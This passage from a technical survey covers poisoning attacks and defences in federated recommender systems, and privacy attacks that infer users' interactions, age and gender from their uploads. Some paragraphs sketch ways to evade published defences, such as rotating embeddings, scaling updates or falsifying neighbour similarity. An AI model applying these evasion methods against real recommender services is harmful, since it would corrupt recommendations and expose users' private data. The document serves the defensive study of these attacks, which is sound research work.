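Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 0.5) and two films have the embeddings (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2). The films' scores are 0.7 and 0.3. If the attack moves both films nine-tenths of the way to their centre, (0.4, 0.2), the scores become 0.52 and 0.48. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04. In the first section's example, a single training step changed a gap by 0.15, so a step of that size could reverse the order.

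Fewer groups do more damage but are harder to create with few malicious clients. The attacker therefore adjusts the number of groups, $K$, during training, raising it if the attack loss has mostly been rising and lowering it if the loss has mostly been falling.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-1M and on Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins by 29,858 people at 40,981 places. The server picked 50 clients per round, and 1 per cent of all clients were malicious, so about six rounds in ten had no malicious client. The table shows how much each attack reduced HR@5, here the share of users whose held-out item ranked in the top five of the whole catalogue. FedAttack is a data poisoning attack that trains with the items closest to the user's embedding as negatives and the farthest as positives.

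| Attack | Matrix factorisation, MovieLens-1M | Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | SASRec, MovieLens-1M | SASRec, Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttack | 5% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| A Little Is Enough | 8% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Fang | 14% | 16% | 17% | 14% |
| ClusterAttack | 31% | 34% | 39% | 32% |

With 0.5 per cent malicious clients, ClusterAttack still reduced HR@5 by about 15 per cent for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M.

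The general defences tested against ClusterAttack all failed to stop it. The trimmed mean and Krum made the recommender much worse even without an attack. Norm clipping and Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best, did little harm but gave little protection.

A server could look for ClusterAttack by checking how many items each upload changes. The attack sends a sizeable gradient for every item, whereas an ordinary device updates only a small part of the catalogue. Yu and colleagues did not test a limit on how many items an upload may change.

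### How UNION filters updates

UNION works against clustering on both the devices and the server. Each honest device adds a contrastive task to its normal training. For each item $v_i$ in its history, it picks another item from the history, $v_i^+$, and 15 items the user has not chosen, $v_j^-$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{cl}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot v_i^+}}{e^{v_i \cdot v_i^+} + \sum_{j=1}^{15} e^{v_i \cdot v_j^-}}$$

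If all the embeddings were identical, each term would be $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$. If the dot product with the chosen item were 3 higher than with each of the others, the term would be about 0.56. Minimising this loss tends to spread the embeddings out evenly.

The server then checks each upload separately by applying it to a copy of the item embeddings, drawing 500 items at random and computing the average squared distance between pairs of them. This gives one number per client, which is lower if the client has pulled the items together. The server uses a statistical test to decide whether the clients' numbers form one group or two. If there are two, it discards every upload in the smaller group. It then combines the remaining uploads using norm clipping or Multi-Krum.

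The check depends on the devices' extra task, which separated the numbers for honest and malicious clients into two clear groups. Without the task, the numbers overlapped.

The next table shows HR@5 for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M with 5 per cent malicious clients. HR@5 was 3.55 per cent with no attack and no defence.

| Defence | FedAttack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | ClusterAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
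| None | 3.20% | 3.15% | 2.79% | 1.95% |
| Multi-Krum and UNION | 3.44% | 3.45% | 3.45% | 3.29% |
| Clipping and UNION | 3.49% | 3.46% | 3.46% | 3.35% |

UNION partly avoids the problem of rarely used items because the server judges whole uploads. The defence requires malicious clients to be a minority of the clients in the round, but outnumbering the honest users of an obscure item does not let them escape the check.

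Yu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about UNION. Malicious clients can see the training code, so they could add the contrastive task to their own loss to look more like honest clients. With 1 per cent malicious clients and norm clipping, the original attack reduced HR@5 by 2.8 per cent, while the modified attack gave an HR@5 of 3.57 per cent, slightly above the figure without an attack. The two parts of the modified loss conflict, so the attack loses most of its effect. The result also suggests that UNION reduces accuracy only slightly.

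Because the server reduces each upload to an average distance, an attacker could also evade the defence by rotating the item embeddings, which can ruin a ranking without changing any distances. For example, if two films have the embeddings (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), a user with the embedding (1, 0.5) scores them at 0.6 and 0.3. Rotating both films a quarter-turn clockwise moves them to (0, −0.6) and (0.6, 0). Their scores become −0.3 and 0.6, which reverses their order, but the distance between them stays the same. A real attacker would have to rotate the embeddings in small steps and match the spreading effect of the honest uploads, while honest users' embeddings partly adjusted to the rotation. Yu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

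The check is also poorly suited to attacks that promote an item. The sample of 500 items usually leaves that item out, and even when the item is included, it appears in only 0.4 per cent of the pairs. Yu and colleagues tested the check only against untargeted attacks.

UNION also requires the server to see each client's complete item gradient, so it conflicts with secure aggregation. The contrastive task makes uploads larger too. A MovieLens-1M user who has rated 166 films would draw about 2,500 contrastive negatives, covering roughly half the catalogue.

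### An attack on news recommenders

News recommenders usually compute an article's embedding from its text, because new articles have no readers to learn from. Attackers therefore have to poison the shared network that reads the text, which every client updates. *UA-FedRec* (2022) presents an untargeted attack on such systems that combines three changes:

- **Article similarity.** The attack pushes the embeddings of similar articles apart and brings those of dissimilar articles together.
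- **User model.** It disturbs the part of the network that infers a reader's interests.
- **Quantity.** It amplifies the malicious updates, presumably by overstating how much data each malicious client holds. If 99 honest clients have 30 examples each and one malicious client claims 300, federated averaging gives the malicious client 9 per cent of the weight instead of 1 per cent.

In tests on two datasets, the attack reduced the quality of recommendations despite existing defences, with as few as 1 per cent malicious clients.

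ClusterAttack lowers the average distance between items by bringing them together. An attack that separates some articles while bringing others together could leave that distance almost unchanged, so it could be difficult for UNION to detect. *UA-FedRec* leaves defences to future work.

### HiCS

The HiCS defence limits how far and how fast any item's embedding can move, without trying to identify malicious clients. *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposed it along with PSMU, the attack that promotes an item to imaginary users with random histories.

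PSMU relies on popularity bias. Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues compared the ten most popular items among imaginary users with random histories to the ten most popular among real users. The lists shared nine items on MovieLens-1M (a Jaccard similarity of 0.82) and all ten on Amazon Digital Music (1.0). An item that does well with the imaginary users is therefore likely to do well with real ones. The attack raises the target item's score above the scores of items already recommended to the imaginary users and of similar products that might replace it.

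The defence has four steps in each round:

1. The server clips every gradient it receives to a fixed maximum length. A very low limit would stop the recommender from learning, so this step alone isn't enough.
2. It adds the clipped gradients to a running total for each item, called the gradient bank.
3. It releases only the largest entries in the bank and uses them to update the model. The other entries stay in the bank and continue to grow.
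4. It clips the released entries again, with a limit based on their average length.

Suppose the bank has entries of length 4, 2 and 0.5 for three items, and the server releases the two largest. Their average length is 3, so the server shortens the first to 3 and leaves the second at 2. The third item's embedding does not change this round.

The bank delays an attack on an obscure item because a few clipped uploads take time to add up to one of the largest entries. It also delays honest users' updates to obscure items. The server needs to see individual gradients for the first step, but can do the rest with totals.

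Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues tested HiCS on MovieLens-1M and Amazon Digital Music with two recommenders, one based on a neural network and one on a graph. They report that it was effective against all existing gradient attacks on federated recommenders at the time. They also aimed to keep its side effects on the recommendations negligible.

Later results are less favourable to HiCS. In the comparison described above, PoisonFRS got past it with very few fake accounts, while PSMU, the attack published alongside HiCS, did badly. Yin and colleagues attribute PSMU's poor results to sparse data, which make it hard to invent histories that resemble real ones. PSMU may therefore have been too weak to test HiCS properly.

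The gradient bank may help PoisonFRS. If the first limit is 1 and a fake account always sends a full-length gradient in the same direction, the target's entry reaches a length of 20 after 20 rounds. Twenty honest gradients of length 0.5 in random directions would typically add up to a length of only about 2.2, because they partly cancel. The attacker can therefore get the target's entry released sooner than those of other items. PoisonFRS achieved its results without any step designed to evade HiCS, so an attacker who planned for the defence might do better.

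Another option is to repair the recommender after an attack. Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues mention FRU, which uses federated unlearning (removing particular clients' influence from a trained model) to reconstruct a damaged recommender efficiently. FRU doesn't stop an attack in progress, and the server would first have to identify the clients to remove.

### When evenly spread embeddings help the attacker

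UNION spreads the item embeddings out to resist an untargeted attack. In *Robust Federated Contrastive Recommender System against Model Poisoning Attack*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that this can make it easier for an attacker to promote an item.

CL4FedRec was originally designed to make recommendations more accurate. It uses contrastive learning, which helps when data are sparse but normally compares many users, whereas a device in a federated recommender holds only one user's data. The server therefore generates a set of synthetic users for devices to use as negative examples. Each device makes a second version of its own user embedding by adding a little noise, and trains the two versions to agree. It then uses them to derive two versions of the item embeddings, which it also trains to agree.

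When they attacked this recommender, it was more vulnerable than one without contrastive learning. Their explanation is that popular items normally occupy a distinct part of the embedding space, as the popularity classifier in PipAttack also suggests. Spreading the embeddings evenly scatters popular items among the rest, so an attacker can find a popular item close to the target and make the target resemble it with only a small change.

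rCL4FedRec, the robust version of CL4FedRec, adds a penalty on the server that keeps the embeddings of items with different popularity levels apart. The penalty doesn't require the server to inspect individual uploads, so it could in principle be combined with secure aggregation.

However, the server needs a rough estimate of each item's popularity. If it based this on the number of devices updating an item, fake accounts could inflate the estimate for the target item and weaken the penalty.

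Yuan, Yang and colleagues tested the defence on MovieLens-1M, Amazon phones, Amazon videos and a set of articles, using Rong, He and Chen's attack and another recent one, apparently PSMU. They report that the robust version resisted these attacks better and made more accurate recommendations. Both attacks are older than the defence, so the tests don't show how well it would resist an attacker who knew about the penalty. The 2025 journal version narrows the title to *Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack*, which fits the focus on promotion.

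The finding raises a serious concern about UNION but does not prove that it has the same weakness. UNION treats items from the same user's history as positive examples, whereas CL4FedRec compares altered versions of the same embedding. Testing UNION with a promotion attack would show whether its protection against untargeted attacks makes promotion easier.

### Mixed-RFA

The DARTS attack on sequential recommenders also came with a defence, mixed-RFA. It uses the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. This resists outliers better than the average, but Qin and colleagues say that it often makes recommendations much worse because it gives too little weight to users with unusual tastes. They therefore combine it with the average:

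$$v = \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i w_i + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{GM}(w_1, \dots, w_m)$$

Here $w_i$ is client $i$'s update, $\alpha_i$ is its weight and GM is the geometric median. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.3, so the average contributes 30 per cent of the result.

Giving the plain average 30 per cent of the weight removes the guarantee. In the first section's example with one malicious client among five, the average was 20.8 and the median, which for single numbers is also the geometric median, was 1.1. The combined value is 0.3 × 20.8 + 0.7 × 1.1 ≈ 7.0. The malicious client could make this as high as it liked by sending a larger number, so mixed-RFA has the same breakdown point as the plain average.

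An attacker who knew the rule could multiply each false update by 10/3 to cancel the reduction in the average. Qin and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses, and they did not test this attack.

Even without scaling, DARTS needed few extra clients to overcome the defence. The table shows its success against SASRec under mixed-RFA.

| Malicious clients | MovieLens-1M, top 5 | MovieLens-1M, top 10 | Steam, top 5 | Steam, top 10 |
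|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 85% | 6% | 44% |
| 0.15% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

On MovieLens-1M, the result is roughly what one would expect if the geometric median blocked the attack and the average let 30 per cent of it through. The 12 malicious clients in the last row would then have the effect of about 3.6 clients, and three were enough to promote the item to most users without a defence. On Steam, by the same calculation, about six malicious clients would have the effect of fewer than two. They reached 71 per cent of users despite the defence, although two clients achieved almost nothing without one. Some of the attack therefore seems to get through the geometric median as well.

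Qin and colleagues also tested two older promotion attacks on MovieLens-1M, including the explicit promotion part of PipAttack. With 0.1 per cent malicious clients and no defence, both attacks put the target in the top 30 for about 30 per cent of users, and mixed-RFA reduced this to 0. But even without a defence, neither attack put the target in more than 0.3 per cent of top-five lists, so mixed-RFA had little to prevent at that cutoff.

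The paper does not report how accurate the recommendations were under mixed-RFA, which is a significant omission because the average was added to preserve accuracy. The server also needs the individual updates to compute the geometric median in the usual way.

Researchers also continue to propose aggregation rules for federated learning in general rather than for recommenders specifically. One example is *EnCAgg* (2026), which clusters clients' updates to counter poisoning that changes during training.

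### Recommenders without a central server

In some recommenders, devices exchange gradients directly and each keeps its own copy of the item embeddings. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a design in which a server only decides which devices communicate with each other. At regular intervals, the server compares compressed versions of the devices' item embeddings and assigns each device the 50 most similar devices as neighbours.

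This limits a malicious client's reach, since it can directly influence only its neighbours. Zheng and colleagues' attack, PAMN, gets around this by giving the malicious clients varied preferences. Each one updates its item embeddings with its neighbours' gradients, then fits a user embedding to 30 random items. A penalty keeps the malicious clients' user embeddings different from one another, so that the server assigns them to different kinds of user. Each client then computes gradients that promote the target and sends them to its neighbours.

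With 1 per cent malicious clients, PAMN put the target item in the top 20 for 86 per cent of users on MovieLens-1M and 92 per cent on Amazon Digital Music, compared with 15 and 3 per cent for PSMU. If neighbours were chosen at random, only about 40 per cent of users would have a malicious neighbour at any one time, so the regular reassignment of neighbours probably helps the attack spread.

PAMN hardly affected accuracy as measured by HR@20, which fell from 36.4 to 36.2 per cent on MovieLens-1M and from 1.26 to 1.24 per cent on Amazon Digital Music. The recommender was already so inaccurate on Amazon Digital Music that the second comparison means little.

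With no server to filter the gradients, each honest device has to protect itself. Zheng and colleagues' defence, UCSU, adapts HiCS for this purpose. A device clips each gradient from a neighbour to a length of 1, adds it to its own gradient bank and releases the largest 10 per cent. It then clips the released gradients again to their average length.

Zheng and colleagues describe the bank inconsistently. In the text, the device deletes every gradient it doesn't release, but in the algorithm it removes only the released ones. Their argument for the defence also depends on keeping the unreleased gradients, because they expect false gradients to stay in the bank until they have built up, while honest gradients dilute them.

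UCSU reportedly reduced the PAMN attack effectively on MovieLens-1M, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The median and Krum also weakened the attack but made recommendations much worse, while clipping alone preserved accuracy but only partly stopped the attack. Removing the clipping from UCSU made it ineffective, and removing its second, adaptive stage increased the target's exposure.

PAMN was not designed to get around UCSU, but an obvious way to do so is to exploit how the server assigns neighbours. Clipping limits the combined length of the false gradients to the number of malicious neighbours, so a device with three of them among its 50 neighbours is fairly well protected. But the server chooses neighbours by the similarity of their item embeddings, which malicious clients can falsify. One per cent of MovieLens-1M's users is 60 clients, enough in principle to supply all 50 neighbours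 for a single user or a small group with similar tastes.

The design also exposes more private data than one with a central server. Each device has to read its neighbours' individual gradients to clip them, so other users can see gradients that only the server would normally receive. PAMN's malicious clients already collect these gradients to imitate their neighbours.

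## Inferring a user's interactions and attributes from recommender updates

Most defences against poisoning need the server to read each device's upload. An honest-but-curious server can infer from the same uploads what a person has watched or bought, and sometimes their age or gender.

### Real and sampled items in the same upload

Mi and colleagues note that when users give star ratings, the size of a gradient can reveal whether a rating was high or low. People often argue that negative sampling protects users, because the server supposedly learns only that an item was either chosen by the user or sampled.

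The example in the first section showed that this argument fails for a single gradient step in matrix factorisation, because the gradients for chosen and unchosen items point in opposite directions. But some devices train a neural network for many passes before uploading, which could make this difference harder to detect. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack for this case in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*.

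The server in their attack has the target user's uploaded item embeddings and the training settings it chose, such as the learning rate and the ratio of sampled to chosen items. It doesn't have the user embedding or any of the user's interactions.

The idea comes from an experiment with three copies of a device's model, which started with the same item embeddings but different random user embeddings. Two copies trained on the same data. The third trained on that data with one item's label reversed, from chosen to unchosen or vice versa. After training, that item's embedding usually differed less between the two copies trained on the same data than between copies trained with different labels. The label therefore affects the upload more than the hidden initial user embedding does.

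Comparing these distances gave the correct label for 94 to 99.9 per cent of users with Fed-NCF, a neural recommender, and 80 to 91 per cent with Fed-LightGCN, which uses a graph of each user's interactions. This test assumes that the server already knows all the other labels, however. A real server has to guess them:

1. It compares the uploaded item embeddings with the ones it sent out. The items that changed are the mixture.
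2. It labels some of these items as chosen, at random but in the known ratio, and the rest as unchosen.
3. It trains its own copy of the model (a shadow model) on these labels, with a random user embedding.
4. It measures how far each item's embedding in the shadow model is from the uploaded one. It assumes that the labels of the closest items are correct and fixes them.
5. It guesses the remaining labels again and repeats the process until it has found the expected number of chosen items.

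The method can start from random labels because most of them are correct. If the user chose one item in five, and the server randomly labels one in five as chosen, 68 per cent of the labels are correct on average.

### One user and six games

Suppose a device trains on six games, A to F, and its user has played A and D. To keep the example small, it uses two sampled games for every played one and a single number for each embedding's change (the real embeddings have 64 coordinates). The server first guesses that the user played A and B.

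| Game | Uploaded change | First guess | Shadow model's change | Distance | Second guess | Shadow model's change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | played | 0.31 | 0.01 | fixed as played | | |
| B | −0.28 | played | 0.29 | 0.57 | unplayed | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | −0.31 | unplayed | −0.30 | 0.01 | fixed as unplayed | | |
| D | 0.27 | unplayed | −0.27 | 0.54 | played | 0.28 | 0.01 |
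| E | −0.33 | unplayed | −0.29 | 0.04 | unplayed | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| F | −0.29 | unplayed | −0.32 | 0.03 | unplayed | −0.26 | 0.03 |

If the server fixes the two closest games each time, it first fixes A as played and C as unplayed. It then guesses that D was played and fixes D as played and B as unplayed. It has now found two played games, so it stops with the right answer.

If the server had been less lucky and guessed E second, it would have fixed B and F as unplayed and been left with D and E. Guessing E again would have produced two large distances, but the server would still have fixed both labels, because it always fixes the closest two.

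Fixing fewer labels at a time reduces such errors but takes more computation. On MovieLens-100K with the neural recommender, Yuan and colleagues got an F1 score of nearly 0.8 when the server fixed 10 per cent of the items in each pass, and below 0.3 when it fixed 90 per cent. Their main results use 20 per cent, so a server that used more computation could do better than those results show.

### How accurate the attack is

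The main tests used four sampled items for every chosen one. The table shows F1 scores for the attack and two simpler methods.

| Recommender | Method | MovieLens-100K | Steam | Amazon phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Random guess | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fed-NCF | Two clusters | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fed-NCF | Shadow model | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fed-LightGCN | Two clusters | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
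| Fed-LightGCN | Shadow model | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The server selects about as many items as the user chose, so the F1 score is roughly the share of selected items that are correct. An average MovieLens-100K user has 106 interactions, so the mixture contains about 530 films. Against Fed-NCF, the server would select about 106 films and get about 63 right, compared with 22 by random guessing. He and colleagues say the attack is over 90 per cent accurate, but that figure matches the easier test in which the server has all the other labels.

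The clustering method may be too weak a comparison. It appears to group the uploaded embeddings by their values, whereas the first section's example suggests grouping them by how they changed after the server sent them out.

Users with fewer interactions were more exposed, which probably explains why the scores for Fed-NCF are higher on Steam and Amazon than on MovieLens-100K. In most cases, the attack also worked better when the server knew which items were the most popular 10%. The server could probably estimate this from the training, as fake accounts do in PoisonFRS.

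Yuan and colleagues suggest that Fed-LightGCN leaks less because more of the learning happens in its private user embeddings. On MovieLens-100K, these embeddings moved about 30 times as far from their starting values as those in Fed-NCF, by the paper's squared-distance measure, while the item embeddings moved about equally far in both models.

### Watching a user over several rounds

The attack uses a single upload, but devices take part in many rounds. In Yuan and colleagues' algorithm, the device samples new negative items each time it trains, whereas the user's chosen items are in every upload. A server could therefore infer the chosen items by keeping only those that appear in all of a device's uploads.

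On MovieLens-100K, an unchosen film has about a 27 per cent chance of being in any one upload. After five uploads, only about two of the 1,576 unchosen films would have appeared every time, along with all 106 chosen ones. The paper doesn't test this. A device can prevent this narrowing by drawing its negatives once and reusing them, as in Rong and colleagues' system, but the shadow-model attack would still work on the fixed mixture.

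Research on federated learning in general points to the same risk. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences each client applies independently are ineffective against powerful membership inference attacks that use information from the whole training process.

### Inferring age and gender

A server may also try to predict a user's personal traits, which is called attribute inference. Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, tested this on MovieLens-100K and MovieLens-1M. Their recommender has three parts, and devices upload all of them:

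- The user component turns a person's features into an embedding and combines it with the embeddings of items they have chosen, using a graph neural network.
- The item component produces the item embeddings.
- A two-layer network takes both embeddings and predicts the user's preference.

The server is assumed to know the age and gender of 10 per cent of users, who have disclosed them willingly or for payment. It divides the change in each user's weights by the learning rate to get an approximate gradient, then trains a small neural network to predict age or gender from this gradient. It then applies the network to everyone else's uploads.

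On MovieLens-100K, the attack inferred users' age group (one of three) with an F1 score of 0.53 and their gender with an F1 score of 0.68. The scores on MovieLens-1M were almost the same. When the server had the attributes of 20 per cent of users, the score for age rose to 0.56 on MovieLens-100K and 0.57 on MovieLens-1M.

The user component leaked the most information, but the item component and the scoring network also leaked some, and the network's first layer leaked more than its last. The attack scored even higher against a federated version of matrix factorisation, reaching 0.58 for age and 0.70 for gender on MovieLens-100K, although that system added noise during training.

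Zhang, Yuan and Yin compared their attack with random guessing, which it clearly beat. Random guessing is a weak baseline for gender, because most MovieLens users are men. If 70 per cent were men, always guessing "man" would be right 70 per cent of the time. Comparing the attack with this rule would show more clearly how much the uploads improve the accuracy of the guesses.

However, the attack probably misses an easy way to read the traits exactly. The user component's input features include age and gender, coded as 1 for the user's group and 0 for the others. Weights attached to a 0 input get no gradient, so a server could identify the age group by checking which weights had changed, unless the device added noise. A designer could close this leak by leaving age and gender out of the features, but the item component would still reflect the user's tastes.

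Ben Mokhtar, Simonet-Boulogne and their co-authors (2023) describe a related attack, the Community Inference Attack. Given a set of target items, it identifies users who belong to the corresponding community, instead of predicting a trait for each user. It needs little computation and also applies when devices exchange models directly, without a server.

### Later attacks on interactions

A 2025 survey by He and colleagues describes an attack called CiCo-MIA that uses causal inference. The attacker builds a shadow recommender from several clients' interactions, then draws a causal graph of how users and items influence each other. Counterfactual reasoning about what the model would have learned without a given influence helps remove misleading effects from other interactions. This could matter because a user's recommendations also reflect what similar people chose.

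The survey describes CiCo-MIA as still effective under local differential privacy because it keeps about 30 per cent of its original performance, but that figure means little without the score for random guessing. Under heavy noise, Yuan and colleagues' attack on Fed-NCF kept 33 per cent of its F1 score on Steam but was barely better than chance. CiCo-MIA also needs interaction data from other clients, which a federated recommender is supposed to keep from the server.

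In *RAIFLE*, the server interferes with training by altering the features of the items it presents to users, which makes it easier to reconstruct their interactions from the updates they send back. The sampled negatives and the shadow-model attack both assume a server that follows the protocol, so tests under that assumption don't cover a server that alters item features.

*FedCRF* (2026) presents a recommender that shares knowledge between product categories, and tests it against an attacker who finds items with embeddings similar to a target item's and uses the interactions with those items to guess who interacted with the target. The attack performed poorly, with very low F1 scores on every dataset. However, Yuan and colleagues' attack uses the difference between a single user's upload and what the server sent, so this test doesn't show that the system would resist it.

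Centralised recommenders leak membership too. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) tried to determine whether a user's data was in the training set. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) targeted individual interactions with rarely used items, which earlier attacks had struggled to infer.

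### Adding noise or limiting what the device uploads

Yuan and colleagues tested two defences against their attack. The first adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda$ to every coordinate of the uploaded item embeddings. They call this local differential privacy, but their formula doesn't first clip the embeddings to limit how much one person's data can change the upload. Without that limit, the noise gives no stated privacy bound $\varepsilon$.

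The second defence adds a penalty to the device's training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \mu\,\lVert V_i^t - V_t \rVert$$

Here $V_t$ contains the item embeddings the server sent, $V_i^t$ contains the ones the device will upload, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the device from changing the item embeddings, so more of the learning has to happen in the private user embedding.

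Each cell of the table shows the attack's F1 score, followed by the recommendation accuracy (HR@10). A good defence lowers the F1 score to about 0.20 without reducing HR@10.

| Recommender and dataset | No defence | Noise, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | Noise, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | Penalty, $\mu$ = 0.1 | Penalty, $\mu$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens-100K | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.35 |
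| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.39 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.60 |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon phones | 0.65 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.17 / 0.39 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.22 / 0.55 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon phones | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.16 |

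The paper concludes that noise stops the attack only by badly damaging the recommendations, which is true of Fed-NCF but less so of Fed-LightGCN. The heavier noise reduced accuracy by 44 to 67 per cent on Fed-NCF and by 13 to 26 per cent on Fed-LightGCN. On Steam, the lighter noise cut the attack's score on Fed-LightGCN from 0.60 to 0.34 and reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

For Fed-NCF, the penalty is clearly the better defence. It brought the attack close to chance on MovieLens-100K and Steam, with accuracy losses of about 4 and 10 per cent at $\mu = 1$. On Amazon, the attack's score never fell below 0.31, so the claim that the penalty reduces the attack to random guessing in all cases is too strong. For Fed-LightGCN on Amazon, the attack did better when the penalty was stronger, so a device can't always get more privacy by raising $\mu$.

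Yuan and colleagues also compare the defences by dividing the fall in the attack's score by the change in accuracy. For Fed-NCF on MovieLens-100K, the ratio is 71 for the penalty and 1.7 for noise. This exaggerates the difference, because accuracy rose only slightly under the penalty, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result.

A more serious weakness is that the penalty shrinks the changes without hiding them. If a device multiplied both uploaded gradients in the first section's example by 0.01, they would still point in opposite directions. A server that knew about the penalty could apply the same penalty when training the shadow model, so that the shadow model's changes would be equally small. The paper doesn't report a test against such a server.

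### Adaptive noise against attribute inference

Zhang, Yuan and Yin argue that adding the same amount of noise to the whole model wastes accuracy, because some parts leak less than others. Their adaptive mechanism clips every weight to a range of ±0.5 and adds Laplace noise (random values that are usually small but occasionally large) with scale

$$\lambda_i = \frac{2 \times 0.5}{\varepsilon_i}$$

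The user component, which leaks the most, has $\varepsilon = 30$ and a noise scale of 0.033. The other components have $\varepsilon$ from 40 to 60. The paper is inconsistent about how to set these values. Its formula treats the item component as the second most vulnerable, but its listed experimental settings give that component the least noise.

On MovieLens-100K, the mechanism reduced the attack's score from 0.53 to 0.43 for age and from 0.68 to 0.56 for gender. A fixed amount of Laplace noise reduced the scores almost as much, to 0.45 and 0.57. The benefit of adaptive noise is mainly in accuracy. Its HR@20 was 10.3 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent with the maximum noise on every part and 10.5 per cent with the minimum.

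The mechanism also worked with other recommenders. The table shows results on MovieLens-100K.

| Recommender | Defence | HR@20 | F1, age | F1, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLightGCN | None | 8.0% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| FedLightGCN | Fixed noise | 7.3% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| FedLightGCN | Adaptive noise | 7.6% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| FedNCF | None | 7.5% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| FedNCF | Fixed noise | 7.0% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
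| FedNCF | Adaptive noise | 7.3% | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Adaptive noise reduced accuracy by 5 per cent or less, but it added little privacy for FedNCF. The protection also depends on the attack method and on how much the server already knows. Against the main recommender on MovieLens-100K, a simple method that compares each user with the most similar known users still scored 0.61 for gender. When the server knew the traits of 30 per cent of users, the neural attack's score for age rose back to 0.50.

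The mathematical guarantee also adds little. With $\varepsilon = 30$, a given value can be up to $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times as likely under one person's data as under another's, and this bound applies to each weight separately. The evidence that the noise protects anyone comes from tests against particular attacks.

People also differ in how much they want to hide. In *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack*, Hu (2023) proposes letting users set their own privacy preferences, so that the system doesn't lose accuracy by protecting traits they are happy to share.

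### Sharing predictions instead of parameters

Devices could instead send predictions, such as scores for a common set of items, and keep their model parameters local. The shadow-model attack would then lack the item embeddings it compares. But each score estimates how much the user likes an item. If the device in the example with six games sent scores of 0.9 for A and D and 0.1 for the others, the server could infer that the user had probably interacted with A and D. To prevent this, the device would have to make its scores less precise or leave out items from its own history, which would give other users' models less to learn from.

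It can also be hard to tell from a system's description what devices share. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Contrastive Federated Sequential Recommendation with LLMs*, call their system LUMOS "parameter-isolated". It uses a language model on the device to generate extra histories for training, which never leave the device. But during training, every selected device uploads its updated model parameters for the server to average, so the server still receives each of these users' individual updates.

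### Why secure aggregation conflicts with filtering

Yuan and colleagues' attack needs the target user's own upload. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of many uploads, so the server can't compare one person's item embeddings with a shadow model's. Unlike adding noise, this defence doesn't make the recommendations less accurate.

Secure aggregation protects users only partially when the data are sparse. A device has to send a masked value for every item in the catalogue to hide which items it trained on. On Steam, that means sending values for 5,134 games instead of about 155, or 33 times as much data. Even then, some totals may contain only one person's update. If 50 devices take part in a round and their updates are spread evenly over the catalogue, about a third of the games will get an update from exactly one device.

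The server wouldn't know which of the 50 devices had sent such an update. But in matrix factorisation, all of a user's item gradients are multiples of the same user embedding, so the server could in principle match gradients that point along the same line and assemble part of an anonymous profile.

The bigger problem is that secure aggregation also hides malicious updates. In the first section's example with one malicious client among five, the server would recover only the total, 104.1. That total might look suspicious, but the server can't remove the false value without discarding the honest ones too. If the malicious client sent 3 instead of 100, the total would be 7.1, which might not look suspicious.

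Without extra cryptography, this rules out most of the filters described so far, including the median, Krum, UNION and HiCS. The popularity penalty in rCL4FedRec is an exception.

One compromise is to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the group averages. With 50 clients in ten groups of five, the server never sees an individual update, but each person is hidden among only five people instead of 50. The median is also easier to corrupt. Five malicious clients, one in each of five groups, could corrupt half the averages and therefore the median, whereas without groups it would take 25. Larger groups would hide people better but let even fewer malicious clients corrupt the median.

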